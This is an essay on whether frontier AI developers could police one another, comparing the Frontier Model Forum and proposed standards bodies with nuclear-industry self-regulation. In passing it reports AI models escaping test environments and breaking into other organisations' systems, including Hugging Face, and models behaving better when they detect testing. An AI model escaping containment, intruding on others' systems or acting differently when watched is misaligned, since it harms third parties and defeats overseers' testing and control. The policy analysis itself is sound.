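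Two earlier events suggest the same thing. In February 2023 Microsoft, one of the most profitable companies in the world, hurried to challenge Google with a chatbot in its Bing search engine, then had to limit conversations within days because the chatbot had insulted and threatened users. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some safety testers days to examine new models instead of the months they once had, and that people familiar with the testing blamed competition. Like the reactor cases, these events can't show how often companies resist the same pressure.

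### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic gave up time against its competitors by postponing its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) better against theft and make its behaviour more reliable. Amodei wrote that no security or safety incident had prompted the decision.

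Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up almost half of its lead. The delay could also be expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. If it would have grown as fast in the next quarter, but all of that growth came six weeks late, Anthropic would lose about $4bn of revenue that quarter. The loss could be much smaller, because existing models keep selling, or larger if customers left permanently.

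Anthropic's delay of its big training run probably has a tiny effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay in December. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its staff can keep finding better methods while the training run waits.

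The group expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model to help build better ones. If developers kept to such a wait the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei wants governments to require would delay it by 126 days.

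These estimates measure how much time the world gains, whereas Anthropic mainly aimed to improve one model. Six weeks may be enough to fix a serious security weakness, even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later than they otherwise would. Outsiders can better judge whether six weeks was enough once they can compare the protections in January with those in November.

The case is consistent with the idea that financial security allows a developer to be careful, since Anthropic had plenty of cash and had just listed its shares. But its founders were unusually worried about AI risk, and richer companies have weakened their promises to pause. Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, but a single morning's price is weak evidence of how they would react to a year's delay.

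## Whether AI developers could police one another

Anthropic could postpone a training run but couldn't make its competitors wait. Reactor owners have more influence over one another, because a company that lets a plant's performance decline has to explain its INPO rating to the heads of the other companies. AI developers have started several joint projects on safety, but none yet gives one company a say in how another behaves.

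### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the Forum's tasks are to identify good practice, support research and help companies share information with one another and with governments. It mainly deals with severe risks, such as AI helping someone to build a biological weapon.

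Most of the Frontier Model Forum's output is advice. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports. The field is still at an early stage, and eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. The Forum's founders and several charities also pay for a research fund that has awarded about $9m in grants.

The Forum comes closest to INPO's work in an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to tell one another about flaws in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous capabilities. In November 2026 the Forum also proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are tricks that get round a model's safeguards. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the scale that security experts use for software flaws. Unlike INPO's ratings, which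 apply to plants and their managers, the Forum's scale applies only to the jailbreak.

The Forum doesn't inspect, rate or fine its members. It could hardly afford inspections, since its revenue was $3m in 2025, while INPO spends about $110m a year. The Forum's directors are mostly heads of policy or public affairs, whereas INPO's are chief executives, who can order changes at a plant.

The Forum also can't make anyone join. According to an article in Lawfare, xAI is the only major frontier developer outside it, but the Forum has no legal authority or government oversight. Applicants need a track record of safety, so the companies that most need pressure from their peers may not qualify. Of the nine developers in the July safety index, only the four with the highest scores belong to the Forum. INPO, by contrast, includes every US reactor operator, however poorly it performs.

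### Plans for something stronger

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that the brokerage industry helps FINRA write rules, inspect firms and discipline or expel members, and that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. Expulsion is a severe penalty because a broker must generally belong to FINRA to deal with the public.

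Under the proposal described in Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), the leading developers would fund a body that runs its own safety tests, and its board would include independent experts and members of the open-source community. Hassabis argued that only industry money could pay for enough computing power and expert staff, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Thomas (2026), who proposed a similar body in April, recounts that Google adopted the idea in June.

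The plan has since weakened. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. They now hope to launch the authority by early 2027 without the government. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that ignored it.

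On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should set up safety controls, have an internal team and then an outside auditor check them, and give both sets of findings to a committee of its own board. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump suggested about ten people would oversee the whole arrangement.

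| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Planned standards authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every US commercial reactor operator | Six companies that chose to join | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far |
| Who checks members | INPO staff and engineers from other members | Nobody | Internal teams and outside auditors | Auditors it has certified |
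| What rivals learn | Every plant's rating | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Nothing required | Not announced |
| Penalties | Dearer insurance, pressure on directors, suspension | None announced | None | Not announced |
| Regulator behind it | NRC | None | None | None |

An audit under the accord could still help a board that wants to know the truth. But a chief executive who controls the board has little to fear from a report that no competitor, insurer or regulator will read.

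### What researchers have recommended

Simpson, Ortega and Trager published their study in January 2025, before most of these plans. They draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power, and conclude that voluntary bodies can do important work because the developers have the expertise and money to address new risks. They make five recommendations to industry bodies and two to national regulators. The Peach Bottom case supports giving both kinds of body a role.

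Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, are less hopeful about voluntary schemes. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares seven US programmes that make companies follow security rules, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Programmes worked less well if they lacked clear requirements, penalties, a way to check compliance or a capable organisation to run them. Of these, the Forum has some advice that could become requirements, but no way to check compliance or impose penalties.

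One proposed industry-led scheme would fill these gaps. A developer would register its model and assess itself, an outside auditor would check the assessment, and a committee would decide whether to certify the company. A public register would list the companies that passed. A company that failed would have to correct the problem and might lose its certificate or have its failure made public, whereas INPO keeps its ratings secret.

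Mitch and colleagues rate this scheme "medium-low" for both security and likely compliance, compared with "high" for rules the government enforces. Companies would have little reason to join except to avoid looking bad, so the organisers might weaken the standards to attract them. But developers may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they are more about protection against theft and misuse than about the chance that a model itself does something dangerous.

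### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could give developers a financial reason to care about one another's mistakes. Cristian Trout (2024) proposed this in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, a workshop paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference. He would follow nuclear law and make the developer alone liable, up to a fixed limit, for a catastrophe caused by its model, even if it had not been careless. The developer would have to carry insurance for that amount. He expects insurers to study the risks, monitor their customers and lobby for stricter safety rules, but he doesn't think they can replace a regulator.

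Nuclear law also makes all reactor owners contribute after a large accident. If five AI developers had to share the cost of any accident equally, a $50bn accident at one of them would cost each $10bn. Inspections that cut one company's yearly risk of such an accident from 2% to 1% would then save each of the other four

$$0.01 \times \$10\text{bn} = \$100\text{m}$$

a year. Together they would save almost four times INPO's annual budget by inspecting a single rival. The scheme would work less well if some developers couldn't pay their share, which is a real possibility for those making large losses. As Dubin and Rothwell's reactor model suggests, it should also charge careful companies less.

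In 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began auditing AI products against its own standard and arranging insurance for those that pass. But the *Financial Times* reported the same year that large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI harms from ordinary business policies. Insurers can pay for a very expensive accident at one customer more easily than for a fault in a popular model that harms thousands of customers on the same day.

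In a companion paper, Trout suggests that the government cover losses too large for private insurers and charge developers according to their risk, which it would estimate by surveying experts. This plan depends on experts being able to tell which companies are more dangerous.

### Whether an accident would hurt rivals or help them

A reactor accident threatens every reactor owner, but an AI accident might not threaten every developer. Governments might restrict them all, or customers might just switch to a competitor. Suppose that a crackdown would cost a rival $50bn, while frightened customers would bring it $5bn of extra business if no crackdown came. If $q$ is the chance of a crackdown, the rival expects to lose from the accident when

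$$50q > 5(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > \tfrac{1}{11} \approx 9\%.$$

A catastrophe would probably pass this test easily, but smaller accidents might not. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The incidents led to calls for new industry-wide rules, but customers kept buying, and revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic grew by almost half in the third quarter.

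An industry body might therefore get more support for preventing catastrophes than for preventing everyday harms, such as a chatbot giving a teenager dangerous advice. Chemical companies similarly seem to have reduced explosions more than pollution.

The test escapes also show why developers need to learn from one another. Three companies had similar failures, just as valves stuck at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. The Forum's information-sharing agreement did not prevent the escapes, though some may have happened before the companies involved could have been warned.

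### What competitors may legally share

Competitors can share a lot of safety information without breaking US competition law. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could normally exchange technical information about cyberattacks. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results.

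Agreeing to slow down is much legally riskier. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that barred members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court held that this could not justify suppressing competition. Developers that agreed among themselves to delay their best models would face the same objection, and customers who had to wait could sue.

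Government supervision can shield agreements between competitors from competition law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that competition law did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission direct power over them. A standards authority with federal oversight might have similar protection, but the one that the three companies now plan probably wouldn't. The stock exchange case is also a warning, because the agreement it protected fixed the prices that brokers charged their customers.

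### Rating a company instead of a model

A safety rating based mainly on testing AI models would not yet be as trustworthy as INPO's. A model may behave better if it can tell it is being tested, and testers can't try everything that millions of users will. The tests can also be hazardous. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

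In October 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute wrote that progress in AI had outpaced several methods for managing its risks, and that dangers were now appearing while companies were still developing a model. A test just before release would come too late for these dangers. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help the industry write better standards but does not seek to impose them.

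The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations rates how well a plant is run, not how likely it is to melt down. An AI inspectorate could similarly check who is allowed to stop a release, how many warnings from safety staff went unanswered, and how easily someone could steal the model. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face hack. Inspectors who interviewed those employees might have learned of the problem in time to act.

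Ratings of a company's habits would also stay accurate longer than ratings of its models, because habits change more slowly. INPO makes a full visit every four years, but an AI developer would release several new models between even yearly visits.

### Developers outside the group

Anyone can copy an open-weight model, unlike a reactor, because its developer has put the trained model online for download. Once people have downloaded it, the developer can't withdraw it, even if an inspector orders it to. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. If the American companies agreed to withhold a dangerous capability, they might gain only a few months to prepare defences, unless the Chinese developers withheld it too.

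All six members of the Forum are American. Nuclear operators have cooperated across a wider political divide. In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose teams review reactors in the United States, Russia and China. But they acted after a catastrophe, and they were not competing to build a technology that governments considered decisive for military power.

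A compulsory body would also need to define which companies must join. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), EU law sets the threshold at models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, while California and New York set it at 10<sup>26</sup>, so a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations is above the threshold in Europe but not in California. Hassabis would instead use capability tests, which would also cover a company that built a powerful model with little computation.

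### Governments that could stand behind an industry body

The European Commission has some of the powers that make reactor operators listen to INPO. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Alphabet had revenue of about $400bn in 2025, 3% of which is about $12bn.

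Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over their escaped agents. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, which could put such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission would have the least power during development, where the AI Security Institute now sees risks emerging.

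The US government relies on AI companies to cooperate. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Officials discussed the details with leading developers in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials kept the rules private and that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. An industry body would struggle to help companies follow the rules when only some of them have seen them.

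*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes three serious proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding safety standards for developers. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as the NRC stations inspectors at reactors. It would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders in unintended ways.

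Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it became law in March 2027, developers could release several generations of models before it applied. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but President Trump opposes strict regulation, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

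### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In July, in *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees asked for government help. In November Amodei proposed legislation that goes further. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block a risky training run. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause, and he warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves.

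*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's plan outside Anthropic as chilly. According to Axios, Trump's adviser David Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. After Amodei's first essay on the subject, in September, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial racing was dangerous but pointed out that Amodei's own company was winning.

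The charge has some force, because fixed costs hurt small companies most. If the required tests cost $100m a year, they would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% at a company with annual revenue of $500m. The Civil Aeronautics Board once protected established airlines from new competitors, admitting no new trunk airline in the forty years before deregulation.

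Some parts of the plan don't fit the charge of regulatory capture. The government could stop Anthropic's own training runs, and the waiting period would apply only to companies with much stronger new models, usually the leaders. A company seeking protection from newcomers would more likely ask for expensive licences and fewer inspectors. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but their support is weak evidence against capture because they also run large developers.

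Companies could also capture regulators by influencing the details of the rules. Khan notes that OpenAI published a full framework for federal law the day after the June executive order, while federal officials were still looking for an approach. Officials who are short of time and experts will be tempted to start from a company's draft.

### A club of five

A small group finds it easier to pay for something that benefits all its members, as Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose an inspectorate would cost $200m a year and reduce the industry's expected losses by $800m. With three equal companies, each would gain about $267m, so any one would be willing to pay the whole cost. With ten, each would gain only $80m and would prefer to let the others pay. A few chief executives can also meet in one room and know who is breaking a promise.

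Unfortunately, economists give much the same reasons to explain how a handful of companies can fix prices. Members of a small group that could agree to be careful could also agree to pass one another's inspections, since each would know that a harsh report on a competitor might bring one in return. INPO's members are less tempted to do this because there are more of them and the NRC inspects the same plants.

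Borrowing inspectors from other members, as INPO does, would also be harder. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might see training methods worth billions of dollars. An AI inspectorate would therefore need more permanent staff, and probably a rule against inspectors joining a competitor soon afterwards.

A club can also use safety standards against companies outside it. In the early 1970s the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which writes safety codes for boilers, issued a letter suggesting that a new shut-off device made by a small company, Hydrolevel, was unsafe. An executive of the dominant manufacturer sat on the society's boiler committee and had helped to arrange the enquiry that led to the letter. His company's salesmen showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable.

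Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, fears something similar in AI. In September 2026 he accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Hassabis's proposal to put independent experts and open-source developers on the board would reduce this danger, especially if they could outvote the companies. FINRA's rules require more governors from outside the industry than from within it. Even so, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) acknowledges that the newspaper had called such bodies opaque and unaccountable a year earlier, but says one may suit AI because the technology moves faster than federal rulemaking.
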